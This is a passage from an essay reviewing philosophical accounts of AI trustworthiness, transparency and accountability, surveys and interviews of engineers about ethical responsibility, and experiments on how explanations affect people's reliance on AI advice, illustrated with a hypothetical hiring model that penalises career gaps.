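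They also argue that an account of trust *ought* to allow for trustworthy AI. AI now diagnoses some cancers much better than doctors, and patients who don't trust it may refuse to rely on it. That is a good reason to want patients to rely on accurate systems, but it doesn't show that what they should feel is properly called trust.

J. Adam Carter raises a more damaging objection to Simion and Kelp's account. YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching, and the account seems to make it trustworthy if it does this perfectly, even while spreading conspiracy theories. Simion and Kelp reply that it would be trustworthy only *at keeping people watching*, just as a gangster who promptly carries out every killing his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. In their view, moral norms bear on whether and how people should use the recommender,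 but not on how trustworthy it is.

The reply is consistent, but it makes trustworthiness much less valuable to the people guidelines are meant to protect. Employers plausibly keep buying hiring software because it shortens recruiters' lists. If that is its function, a model that shortens lists efficiently and deducts eleven points for career gaps fulfils it. Simion and Kelp could answer that employers keep buying the software because it finds good staff, so the deduction may be a malfunction. But then the nurse's complaint would depend on why employers kept buying the software, which has little to do with whether the deduction was fair to her.

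Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, avoids the problem by rating systems on more than one scale. Following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, he separates *performance trust*, the trust that a system is capable and reliable, from *moral trust*, the trust that it is sincere and ethical. A weapon that reliably hits enemy vehicles without checking for civilians does well only on performance. One with safeguards that sometimes stop it from firing may hit fewer vehicles but be more ethical. Wood suggests that soldiers and doctors who use such systems should begin by thinking of themselves as being like dog handlers, because a handler clearly remains responsible for what the dog does. An engineer who took this view would report performance and moral safeguards separately and help train the people who use the system.

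### Trusting people through the system

Many philosophers would rather place trust in the people around a system than in the system itself. In Ryan's example of an eBay auction, buyers *rely* on the website and its recommendations, but they *trust* the company, or the people who work there, to protect them from scams. Fei Song, in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), defines trustworthy AI as requiring both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it.

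Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if everyone in it has good will and every component is reliable. In the hiring case, the recruiters, engineers and managers may all mean well, while a learned deduction and a threshold chosen for convenience combine to shut out people who took time off to care for relatives. Good will has to include a willingness to look for such effects, and someone needs to be responsible for doing so.

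Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust in AI as trust in relationships that AI mediates. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships with others, and criticise frameworks that treat trust as something a developer can design, measure and certify. They want developers to work with communities over the long term, and think any framework for trust should include records of whom the developers consulted and how those people's values influenced the design. They also point out that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may rationally distrust AI, however well it complies with a standard.

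On this view, an engineer can't finish making a system trustworthy before its release. She might invite nurses who have returned from career breaks to help decide how the model treats gaps in employment, and keep consulting them as it changes. This would be easier in a clinic or school, where the same people meet for years, than in hiring, where the nurse applied once and may never learn the vendor's name. A nurses' union could maintain the relationship on her behalf.

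Much of this dispute is about the word "trustworthy". Ryan would have the engineer run many of the same tests as Simion and Kelp would. But Ryan would delete the word from the description of the model, while Simion and Kelp would keep it if the tests went well. The difference matters in practice if the word leads a hospital to ask about the model's accuracy and forget to ask who will answer its complaints.

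### Openness that people can check

These arguments leave open how much the vendor should disclose. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) doubted the popular belief that greater openness restores trust. She observed that reports of public mistrust had grown while British institutions published more about themselves. This evidence is thin, partly because, as O'Neill herself warned, such reports shouldn't be taken at face value. People tell pollsters that they distrust companies but still drink the water those companies supply.

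Her stronger argument is that people can place trust well only if they can trace a particular claim or promise to a particular source and check whether that source is honest and reliable. More information doesn't help if they can't assess it. Suppose the vendor concludes in a sixty-page system card that its model is fair. The nurse can't repeat the tests or question whoever wrote the conclusion. She would gain more from one page showing the employment dates that the software extracted from her CV, with the name of someone who can correct them. She knows the dates, so she can check the page in a minute, and if it is right, she has some reason to believe the next thing the vendor tells her.

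O'Neill thinks deception, not secrecy, is the main threat to trust. Families and doctors keep many things confidential without losing trust. Openness can even make people less honest. An employer who knows that others will read a reference may write something bland and evasive. A firm can also mislead with true statements. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that a person who says only what she believes can still be dishonest if she tells her listener less than the exchange requires. If a hospital asks whether the model disadvantages women, the vendor may truthfully reply that the model is not given applicants' sex. That reply is still dishonest if the vendor knows that the model's deduction for career gaps falls mostly on women.

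O'Neill recommends what she calls intelligent accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge an institution's work and report on it. The nurse would then have to trust those people. O'Neill accepts this, because no set of checks can remove the need for trust altogether.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the idea that seeing a system is enough to know how it works and govern it. They describe ten limits of transparency, including that openness can be disconnected from power, that it can favour seeing over understanding, and that a system may change after someone has looked at it.

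All three limits apply to the hiring model. If the vendor sent the nurse the billions of numbers that make up its language model, she wouldn't understand them. An expert who did understand them still wouldn't find the threshold of 60, which isn't in the model, and couldn't lower it. By the next quarter, the vendor would have retrained the model. Ananny and Crawford want people to understand the whole system of software and people, rather than look inside one component. *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems* treats these limits as "openings" and proposes written and visual accounts of public-sector systems that different groups would find relevant and useful.

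### Relying on a good record

Openness is difficult, but people may not need to see inside a system to have good reason to rely on it. *Reliabilism*, a view in the theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. For example, most people are justified in trusting what they see without knowing any optics. For AI, this implies that a long and honestly tested record can justify reliance on an opaque model. The philosophers Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a version of this view for medical AI in 2021. Alex John London made a similar point about medicines in 2019, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

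IBM's guidelines, as Reinhardt quotes them, take the opposite view: "we don't blindly trust those who can't explain their reasoning". But people often sensibly rely on a mechanic who can hear that something is wrong with an engine and can't explain how they know.

Simion and Kelp take an intermediate position, that the need for explanation depends on what a system is for. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because people whose mortgage applications fail need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic system needn't be particularly explainable to patients, because a layperson would understand little of a complicated diagnosis. Hiring is closer to credit scoring than to diagnosis. Their view of medicine seems hasty, though, since a patient may understand enough to ask for a second opinion, and her doctor may understand much more.

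A record can also fail to hold in new conditions. Suppose the vendor tests its model on 10,000 applications, 300 of them with a career gap. The model agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 95% of the applications without gaps and 60% of those with gaps, so its overall agreement rate is 94%. If a quarter of the applicants at one hospital have gaps, its agreement rate there will be only about 86%. The relevant figure for the nurse is 60% in either case. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, make the general point that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise its limits in a particular case. They want systems to tell users when an output needs checking and what to do about it.

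In hiring, the record may also fail to measure the right thing. If a model misses a tumour, a later biopsy can reveal the mistake. But nobody sees how a rejected nurse would have done the job, so the vendor can only measure how often the model agrees with recruiters, who may have the same fault.

The nurse would need to know about the eleven points to contest her score, and she wouldn't learn about them even from an excellent record. Karnatak and colleagues argue that relying on a particular output is justified only if people can, in practice, inspect, question and contest it. They don't think an explanation or a list of citations alone is enough.

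A reliabilist could accept nearly all of this. The hospital chain has to decide whether to use the model for thousands of applications. The best evidence it can get is probably a good track record, broken down by group and checked on the chain's own applicants. The nurse is disputing one decision, so she needs the reasons for it.

### Four models of how the three interact

In the most familiar model, openness leads to accountability, which leads to trust. The best argument for it is that people can't question a decision they don't know about. For example, the nurse can't complain about the score if the hospitals keep it secret.

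But openness doesn't lead to accountability if nobody uses the information. *Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms can't be held accountable without a critical audience. The vendor might publish all its test results, including the 60% figure on page forty, and find that no regulator, journalist or customer reads that far. Even when openness does lead to accountability, it may not increase trust. If a regulator reads the figure and makes the vendor explain itself, applicants may trust the vendor less, as they should. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, O'Neill says trustworthiness is more important than trust and wants people to match their trust to it. A rise in trust is therefore a poor test of whether openness has worked.

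Bryson treats accountability as a substitute for trust. This approach protects people who have no good reason to trust anyone involved. Potter's female employees are safer with an enforceable law than with their employer's conscience. But someone has to enforce accountability. If the hospital chain hires an auditor to read the vendor's logs, it depends on the auditor's honesty, and if it hires a second auditor to check the first, it has to trust the second. Accountability can reduce the number of people the nurse has to trust, perhaps from everyone at the vendor to a few auditors, but not to zero.

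*Accountability without full disclosure* is the model that Joshua Kroll and colleagues developed in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They wanted organisations to be able to prove that they had applied the same fixed rule to everyone without publishing the rule. In the hiring case, the method would work roughly as follows:

1. Before any applications arrive, the vendor combines its scoring rule with a secret random number, computes a short code from them, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the vendor can't later produce a different rule that matches it. Cryptographers call this a *commitment*.
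2. The vendor scores the nurse's CV. If *f* is the rule and *x* is her CV, then *f*(*x*) = 52.
3. The vendor sends her a *zero-knowledge proof*, which is a piece of data that shows a statement to be true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the rule behind the published code gives her CV a score of 52.
4. The nurse, or someone she asks, checks the proof with ordinary software. A court could also order the vendor to reveal the rule, and use the code to confirm that it is the right one.

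This method protects trade secrets and makes it harder for applicants to game the rule. It also gives the nurse assurance about which code the vendor ran, which publishing the source code would not. It fits O'Neill's demand for claims that people can check, although she would need to trust whoever told her the mathematics was sound.

A vendor that consistently applied a bad rule, such as taking eleven points off for every career gap, would still pass. Kroll and colleagues recognise that a rule can be regular and still unfair, and they discuss designing systems so that an overseer can verify other properties too. But somebody must decide beforehand which properties matter, and nobody at the vendor had thought about career gaps. The proof would also be valid if the software had misread the nurse's dates, because it shows only that the vendor applied the rule to whatever text the software had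 extracted.

On the *conflict* model, openness and accountability can damage what they are supposed to protect. Openness may lower trust, which experiments can test. The philosophical argument is that it can make experts worse at their work. O'Neill worries that people under scrutiny will give false reasons for what they do. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks the result can be worse if they cannot or will not lie, because they may then act only on reasons that outsiders can understand. Suppose an experienced recruiter wants to interview a low-scoring nurse because she knows that the ward sister who wrote the reference rarely praises anyone. If the software makes her choose a reason from a public list and none fits, she may let the rejection stand.

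One objection to this argument is that a hunch may be a prejudice. A recruiter who must give a reason that outsiders can understand will find it harder to reject a nurse because of her accent. Whether scrutiny prevents enough bias to justify the loss of expertise probably depends on the job and on whether the people who read the reasons understand the work.

Blame can discourage candour. If a vendor dismisses any engineer whose model turns out to be biased, an engineer who discovers after release that her model penalises career gaps has a strong reason to keep quiet and a reason not to test for such bias next time. O'Neill saw something like this in British public services, where doctors and teachers spent time compiling evidence to protect themselves against complaints.

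American aviation shows that the conflict isn't inevitable. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but it generally doesn't use the reports to do so, and it waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so pilots can still be punished for those.

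## What engineers say in surveys and interviews

Engineers at a Nordic workshop in September 2020 asked for something like the protection that American pilots have. They accepted that they should answer for the AI systems they build, but many were unsure exactly what that covered, or whom they could tell when something was wrong. Interviews with engineers elsewhere suggest that even those who know what is wrong and have told their managers often can't get it fixed, which may be a harder problem to solve.

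### The Nordic workshop

The Association of Nordic Engineers, which represents engineers' unions, organised the two-day online workshop with IEEE, the think tank DataEthics and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen. Participants came from unions in the five Nordic countries and from IEEE's membership in Britain, Spain, Portugal, Russia and the United States. Most were practising engineers, and several had worked on IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* (2021), the account of the workshop by Irina Shklovski's Copenhagen team and its partners, doesn't give the number of participants.

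Participants first read a short paper on the gap between principles and practice and answered an anonymous questionnaire. They then split into four groups, each with a real case: a companion robot, software that tracks employees' productivity, a project that uses health data to predict healthy ageing, and algorithms that predict students' exam grades. Each group worked out what obligations engineers had in its case and what they would need to meet them. The groups then imagined that everyone in the world used the product, and asked what its makers had overlooked and who should have thought of it. At the end, all the participants met and agreed on a list of proposals.

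The questionnaire showed that most respondents knew of several sets of ethics guidelines, but that engineers weren't actively using many of them. The respondents were willing to spend two days discussing AI ethics, so engineers in general probably use the guidelines even less. Participants found the codes of the Association for Computing Machinery and IEEE too vague to apply to the specific technologies they might build.

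Shklovski's team grouped the participants' worries under documentation, explainability, distributed responsibility and governance. The engineers saw documentation as the main way to achieve transparency. They wanted to record why they had made each design choice and what setting they had designed for, since a robot meant for elderly care may be unsuitable for children. They also suggested that co-workers could write down what a project was for and hold one another to it. But good documentation takes time that tight schedules don't allow, and firms keep some of it secret.

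The participants agreed that nobody can fully explain some systems, and many wanted a human expert to make the final decision instead. One participant, Erik Mowinckel, argued that experts and models make different mistakes. He said a model rarely misses a true case but raises false alarms, which an expert is good at rejecting. The expert would also be responsible for the outcome, he said, whereas it is hard to say whose fault a mistake is when seven teams have worked on the model.

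His first argument depends on what the expert sees. The hospital chain's recruiters can reject a weak candidate the model selected, but they never see the nurse's application. In his second argument, he comes close to recommending what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Among other difficulties, participants recognised that experts are also biased and are far too slow to check every decision. Some preferred more testing before release, though Ali Hessami, who helped run an IEEE certification programme, thought that systems that keep changing need real-time monitoring.

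Discussions of responsibility raised more questions than they answered. The engineers insisted that people, never algorithms, are responsible for outcomes, and they accepted a share of that responsibility. They resisted taking sole responsibility because many felt unable to recognise an ethical issue or lacked the power to act on one, so they wanted clear duties and a governance framework that named the people to consult. If the vendor's engineer knew that testing for career gaps was her job and that a particular colleague had to review the results, she would know when she had done enough, and others would know whom to ask. Inger Annie Moe, another participant, thought people in hierarchical workplaces were more likely to assume that someone else was taking responsibility.

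### Protection for engineers, penalties for wrongdoing

All four groups wanted protection for whistleblowers. Engineers work under managers and often under confidentiality agreements, so those who suspect harm may have nobody safe to tell. Participants proposed an independent body outside the workplace, or an ethics officer within it. The EU had already adopted a directive on protecting whistleblowers in October 2019, and the Danish engineers' union offered legal advice and compensation to members who lost their jobs after speaking out. The Nordic association had lobbied for the directive since 2014 and had an interest in the conclusion that unions matter here, but the groups had good reasons of their own to raise the subject.

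They also wanted a *no-blame culture*, in which people can admit mistakes without punishment. Ansgar Koene, a participant from the consultancy EY and the University of Nottingham, said that the aviation industry learns from its accidents because people who cooperate with an investigation generally escape liability unless there is evidence of criminal neglect. In health care, by contrast, the fear of lawsuits keeps people from discussing problems openly. The argument for a no-blame culture is strong in AI because many of its harms are unexpected. An engineer can follow every standard and still be the first to discover that her model treats people unfairly. If she keeps quiet, the next team may repeat her mistake.

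Yet many of the same participants thought commercial interests would usually override ethics unless governments threatened companies with penalties, and they wanted clearly unethical practice to have consequences even for individuals. They reconciled the two positions by saying that engineers who didn't intend harm and who took an active part in discussing ethics should not be punished for their decisions. A company might lose its certificate if it failed to meet the standard.

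This leaves out carelessness. The engineer who skipped the test for career gaps to meet a deadline intended no harm, so the workshop's rule would protect her, and "criminal neglect" seems too strong a term. A better rule might protect her if she reported the skipped test promptly, but not if she hid it. American aviation treats pilots' violations in much the same way. In either case, she would still have to explain herself, and her firm could still have to compensate applicants.

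### Concerns without the power to act on them

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers, in an open question, whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system someone asked them to work on. They received 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The study wasn't limited to AI, although most of the interviewees were building "smart" machines.

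What happened next depended heavily on how much of the business a concern called into question.

| Target of the concern | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An error in a simulation of construction cranes | The firm investigated and found a data entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that would deny some people insurance | The client rejected a fix, and the engineer resigned after his manager threatened to fire him |
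| A product | Telecoms software that an engineer suspected of serving state surveillance | He felt powerless and cut back his effort |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought that raising it would amount to asking the founders to close the firm |

In the insurance case, the engineer had noticed the problem and designed a remedy in which the software would answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary so that someone could check them. Ethics checklists and training are meant to produce this behaviour, but the remedy achieved nothing because the client didn't care and the engineer had no authority to insist.

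Some engineers did influence their managers. One refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered the update. A researcher worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to switch from identifying faces to checking whether two photographs showed the same person. He argued that the team was too short of staff for the harder task of identifying people. This was shrewd, but it weakens traceability, because anyone who later read the project's records might find only a decision about staffing.

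Widder (2022) had been more optimistic about engineers' power in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, an article for programmers. He advised those whose concerns went unanswered to look for other work, which he expected them to find quickly and with little loss of pay. Several engineers in the later study found changing jobs harder. Some had families to support. Immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs might have to leave the country if they didn't find another soon. Others had savings, and one had recently received life insurance money after his father's death. An engineer's freedom to object thus depended partly on personal finances.

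A more recent survey, Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2026), broadly supports this picture. Most of the Silicon Valley developers surveyed recognised their products' power over civil liberties and political debate, but often faced ethical dilemmas and pressure from their superiors. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that the survey reached 421 developers in 2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties".

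The second figure is hard to interpret because the example given, a security feature that surveils citizens, could mean anything from airport cameras to software for tracking dissidents. Respondents who pictured the airport weren't necessarily admitting to anything unethical. Andrew Duca, a software company founder whom IT Brew interviewed, thought developers had become more afraid to speak up because they doubted they could find another job. If he is right, Widder's advice from 2022 is less useful now.

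### Whom engineers hold responsible

Engineers who object often fail because they lack power, but many never object because they think the problem is someone else's responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects, all but one of them men. The paper traces this attitude partly to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into parts so that someone working on one part can ignore the details of the rest. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also makes it easy to treat a harm as one of the details to ignore.

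Interviewees passed responsibility along the supply chain. Near the top, one who made general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. In the middle, a developer of translation software expected the next engineer to know about bias and placed "final responsibility" with the client who deployed it. Near the bottom, a technical lead whose firm sold virtual-reality software to the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". In the hiring case, the language model's supplier could sincerely believe that the vendor was responsible, and the vendor could believe the same of the hospital chain.

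The interviewees did care about harm. One woman's team had a client who wanted to track garment workers' movements. She watched the footage, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would mark their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project low priority until the client left. Widder and Nafus note that she may have been the only one who looked at the data. Nearly half of the interviewees also brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which gave them an accepted way to discuss harm at work. This is a modest argument for legislation, since engineers may find it easier to cite a law than an ethical principle.

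Widder and Nafus doubt that checklists can help much if they require each developer to foresee every use of a component. They prefer to start from the working relationships a developer has or could build. For instance, the vendor's engineers could ask the hospital chain how it sets its threshold and tell the model's supplier what they learn. This is more reasonable to ask of any one person, but it helps the nurse only if everyone in the supply chain passes the information on.

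In Australia, Orr and Davis (2020) asked 21 practitioners, seven each from companies, the public sector and universities, who was ethically responsible for AI. In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, they report that the practitioners spread responsibility widely. In the practitioners' view, lawmakers, employers and clients set the limits, practitioners worked within them, and users and the machines affected what happened afterwards. Practitioners saw the law as the minimum, and some treated ethics as an extra. One relied on the values of a "highly, highly ethical company" but couldn't remember its motto.

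The engineers did accept some responsibility, because their clients rarely understood the technology. As one put it, someone is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". How the work is done can matter a good deal ethically. The hospital chain asked for a shorter list of applicants, and the vendor's engineers decided to train the model on recruiters' past decisions.

Orr and Davis conclude that practitioners saw machines as responsible parties, which would contradict the Nordic engineers, but the interviews they quote support a weaker claim. One practitioner imagined defending a fatal medical error as an accident that careful people had failed to foresee, and another worried that a system meant to improve lives might make them worse. Neither blamed the machine, and both were closer to Matthias's view that some outcomes of learning systems escape their makers' control.

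Later research has built on these findings more than it has revised them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains and attributes it partly to weak standards and poor record-keeping. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites the interviews by Widder and Nafus to support the point that modularity diffuses responsibility. Those interviews took place before coding agents became common, and an engineer who hasn't written her own module may feel even less responsible for it.

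### Engineers as users of AI

Engineers now depend on other people's AI systems in their work, and many are wary of them. In a 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output and 46% distrusted it. Distrust had risen from 31% a year earlier, yet 84% used AI tools or planned to. The most common complaint was about answers that were almost right. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so these levels may have changed.

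High use and low trust are compatible, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. The question was also about accuracy, so it measured confidence in the tool's performance rather than trust in Baier's sense. Someone who trusted AI to write a test script but not to handle passwords had to give one answer for both.

The public seems to trust AI more than engineers do. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. The difference doesn't show that engineers trust AI less because they know more about it, since the survey of engineers asked about the accuracy of output in a particular job and the Melbourne study asked about AI systems more generally. The Melbourne study also found that 66% of employees who used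 AI at work had relied on its output without checking it, a larger share than the 46% of respondents who were willing to trust AI.

In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and two co-authors (2026) observed 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and asked them to say what they were thinking as they worked. Participants explored a topic with an AI tool of their choice, then used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through networks of citations, to pick out possible research directions. They followed one direction further with Elicit, which uses language models to search and summarise papers, and judged the quality of its summaries.

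The researchers were accountable for any false claim in their work, but the tools sounded equally confident about everything, so it was hard to tell which claims most needed checking. They also struggled to find out where a statement came from or why a tool had selected certain papers. Their trust varied with the task and was easily lost. They developed ways to compensate for these problems, and Gautam and Choi conclude that the tools often added mental effort instead of reducing it.

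Most of the doctoral students were well advanced and had learned to do research before AI tools were widespread, so they had the skills to be suspicious. Newer students might have noticed less. The students may also have checked more carefully in these sessions than in ordinary work because someone was watching.

Programmers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, argue that agents now produce too much code for people to inspect it all. They propose that engineers instead examine selected evidence, such as the agent's main decisions, assumptions and points of uncertainty, and that monitoring continue after release. The paper does not test this proposal. Much would depend on who selects the evidence. If the agent does, and it is as confident when wrong as the tools in the think-aloud study were, an engineer could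 approve a summary that omits a decision she needed to review.

### What self-reports cannot show

None of the interview studies can show how common ethical concerns are. Widder and colleagues acknowledge this, since they sought people with such concerns. They recruited partly through the Stack Overflow blog, where Widder's article on ethical AI ended with an invitation to a ten-minute survey. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 engineers have a serious concern. If 5% of those 1,000 respond, but only 0.1% of the other 9,000 do, the survey gets 50 responses from worried engineers and nine from the rest. About 85% of the respondents would then be worried, compared with 10% of the engineers. Such a sample is still useful for learning what can happen to an engineer who objects, because a single case is enough to show that a good technical fix can fail.

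People also tend to describe themselves favourably. An engineer who resigned over a project may remember being more certain and outspoken than she was. All the participants in the Nordic workshop chose to have their names attached to their quotations, which would not have encouraged them to criticise their employers or admit their own failures. In Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, this tendency would probably lead respondents to understate their willingness to restrict others' freedom, so it is unlikely to have inflated the 74% figure, however they interpreted the question.

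Another weakness of trust surveys is that people may not act on what they say. A developer who reports distrusting AI may still accept every suggestion, and one who reports trusting it may still run every test. Researchers can't tell from either answer whether the developer's reliance is appropriate. To find out, they have to give people advice whose accuracy they already know and watch what people do with it.

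## Experiments on openness, accountability and reliance

Experimenters who study reliance typically vary one thing about an AI system's advice, such as whether it comes with an explanation, and count how often people follow it. Most of these experiments test explanations. Far fewer test the effect of holding someone accountable for a decision, although accountability appears in the codes almost as often as transparency.

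### Deciding twice

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people agree with the AI, but a recruiter who agrees with a model on 90% of applications may be relying on it or might have reached the same conclusions without it. Experimenters therefore often ask people to decide twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this method.

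In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their first answer was wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that they resist when their first answer was right.

Suppose the hospital chain tests the hiring model on 100 old applications, and a panel of experienced recruiters has already decided which applicants deserved an interview. A recruiter decides on each application, sees the model's recommendation, and decides again. An equally good colleague does the same, but also sees an explanation for each recommendation.

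| Who was right at first | Cases | Right in the end, without explanations | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Only the recruiter | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 80 |

Without explanations, adoption is 24 out of 30 (80%) and resistance is 4 out of 10 (40%). With explanations, adoption rises to 90% and resistance falls to 30%. Accuracy improves from 78 to 80 even though the recruiter is worse at catching the model's mistakes. If the chain measured only accuracy, it would call the explanations a success.

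The success is also smaller than it looks, because the model alone is right in 80 cases and the chain could get the same result without the recruiter. A recruiter who could always tell good advice from bad would be right in 90. With the explanations, the recruiter avoids three more of their own errors but accepts one more of the model's. If each of the model's errors does more than three times as much harm as one of the recruiter's, perhaps because the model's errors repeatedly affect the same group of applicants, the explanations increase the total harm.

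A good result with one model may not hold for another. Suppose the chain starts hiring for a specialty the model handles badly, so that only the model is right in 10 cases and only the recruiter in 30. At the same rates of adoption and resistance, the recruiter now gets 70 right without explanations (50 + 8 + 12) and 68 with them (50 + 9 + 9).

The ten cases in which the recruiter and the model both start out wrong don't count towards either measure. This is a weakness, because recruiters have the least reason to reconsider a mistake when the model confirms it.

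### A model people could see inside

Many researchers expected people to catch more of a model's mistakes if they could see how it worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some people saw how much each feature added to the predicted price, while others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

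People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the opaque eight-feature version. Their own adjustments made the estimates less accurate on average.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment much too high. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, had similar results.

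The third experiment asked for an estimate before and after the model's prediction, and measured how far people moved:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the first estimate, *m* the model's prediction and *u*₂ the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. But people with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that estimating first let people notice the unusual apartments before the model's details overwhelmed them. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the clear model's disadvantage.

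If they are right, asking people to decide twice makes them more careful, and so changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. The hospital chain's recruiters see the score before they open the CV, and they may not open the CV at all. Experiments in which people decide before seeing the system's output may therefore make human oversight look better than it is in the workplace.

### Explanations and sources from a language model

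A language model gives its reasons in fluent prose, which is harder to ignore than a table of coefficients. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Overall accuracy in the last column is the average for Theta's right and wrong answers.

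| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the invented hiring test, explanations alone made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy went up. Sources alone were better because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

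In the first row, people agreed more often with bare answers that were wrong, probably because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the one that seemed natural. Participants answered each question only once, so the experiment can't distinguish the people Theta persuaded from those who already thought the same.

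Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the answer to the question about Brazil was yes, but the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People were less likely to accept these answers than wrong answers with no explanation. An explanation can therefore help people notice a wrong answer if it contains a visible contradiction. Such contradictions will presumably become rarer as language models get better at writing consistent explanations, even for wrong answers.

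Participants could also write a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, they did so 65% of the time if there was no explanation and 28% of the time if there was one. A plausible explanation seems to leave people with fewer questions to ask, even when it's wrong. This is some evidence against the hope that openness leads to accountability, which on Bovens's definition needs a forum that asks questions.

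### Explanations of what would have changed the result

Some researchers think the problem is the type of explanation. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. A *point* counterfactual gives a single case, so the nurse might learn that she would have scored 63 without her employment gap. An *interval* counterfactual gives a range, such as "any gap shorter than six months would have kept you above 60".

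In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to receive point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, scores for each feature's importance, or no explanation. Participants estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. In the last part, they chose for each of 30 houses whether the AI's estimate or their own should count, and better results raised their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

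When they could see the AI's prediction, people who saw intervals made better estimates than people who had no explanation. They also chose the AI more often later, but were no better at guessing what it would predict for a new house. When three of the ten facts about a house were hidden, the explanations did not significantly change how often people chose the AI.

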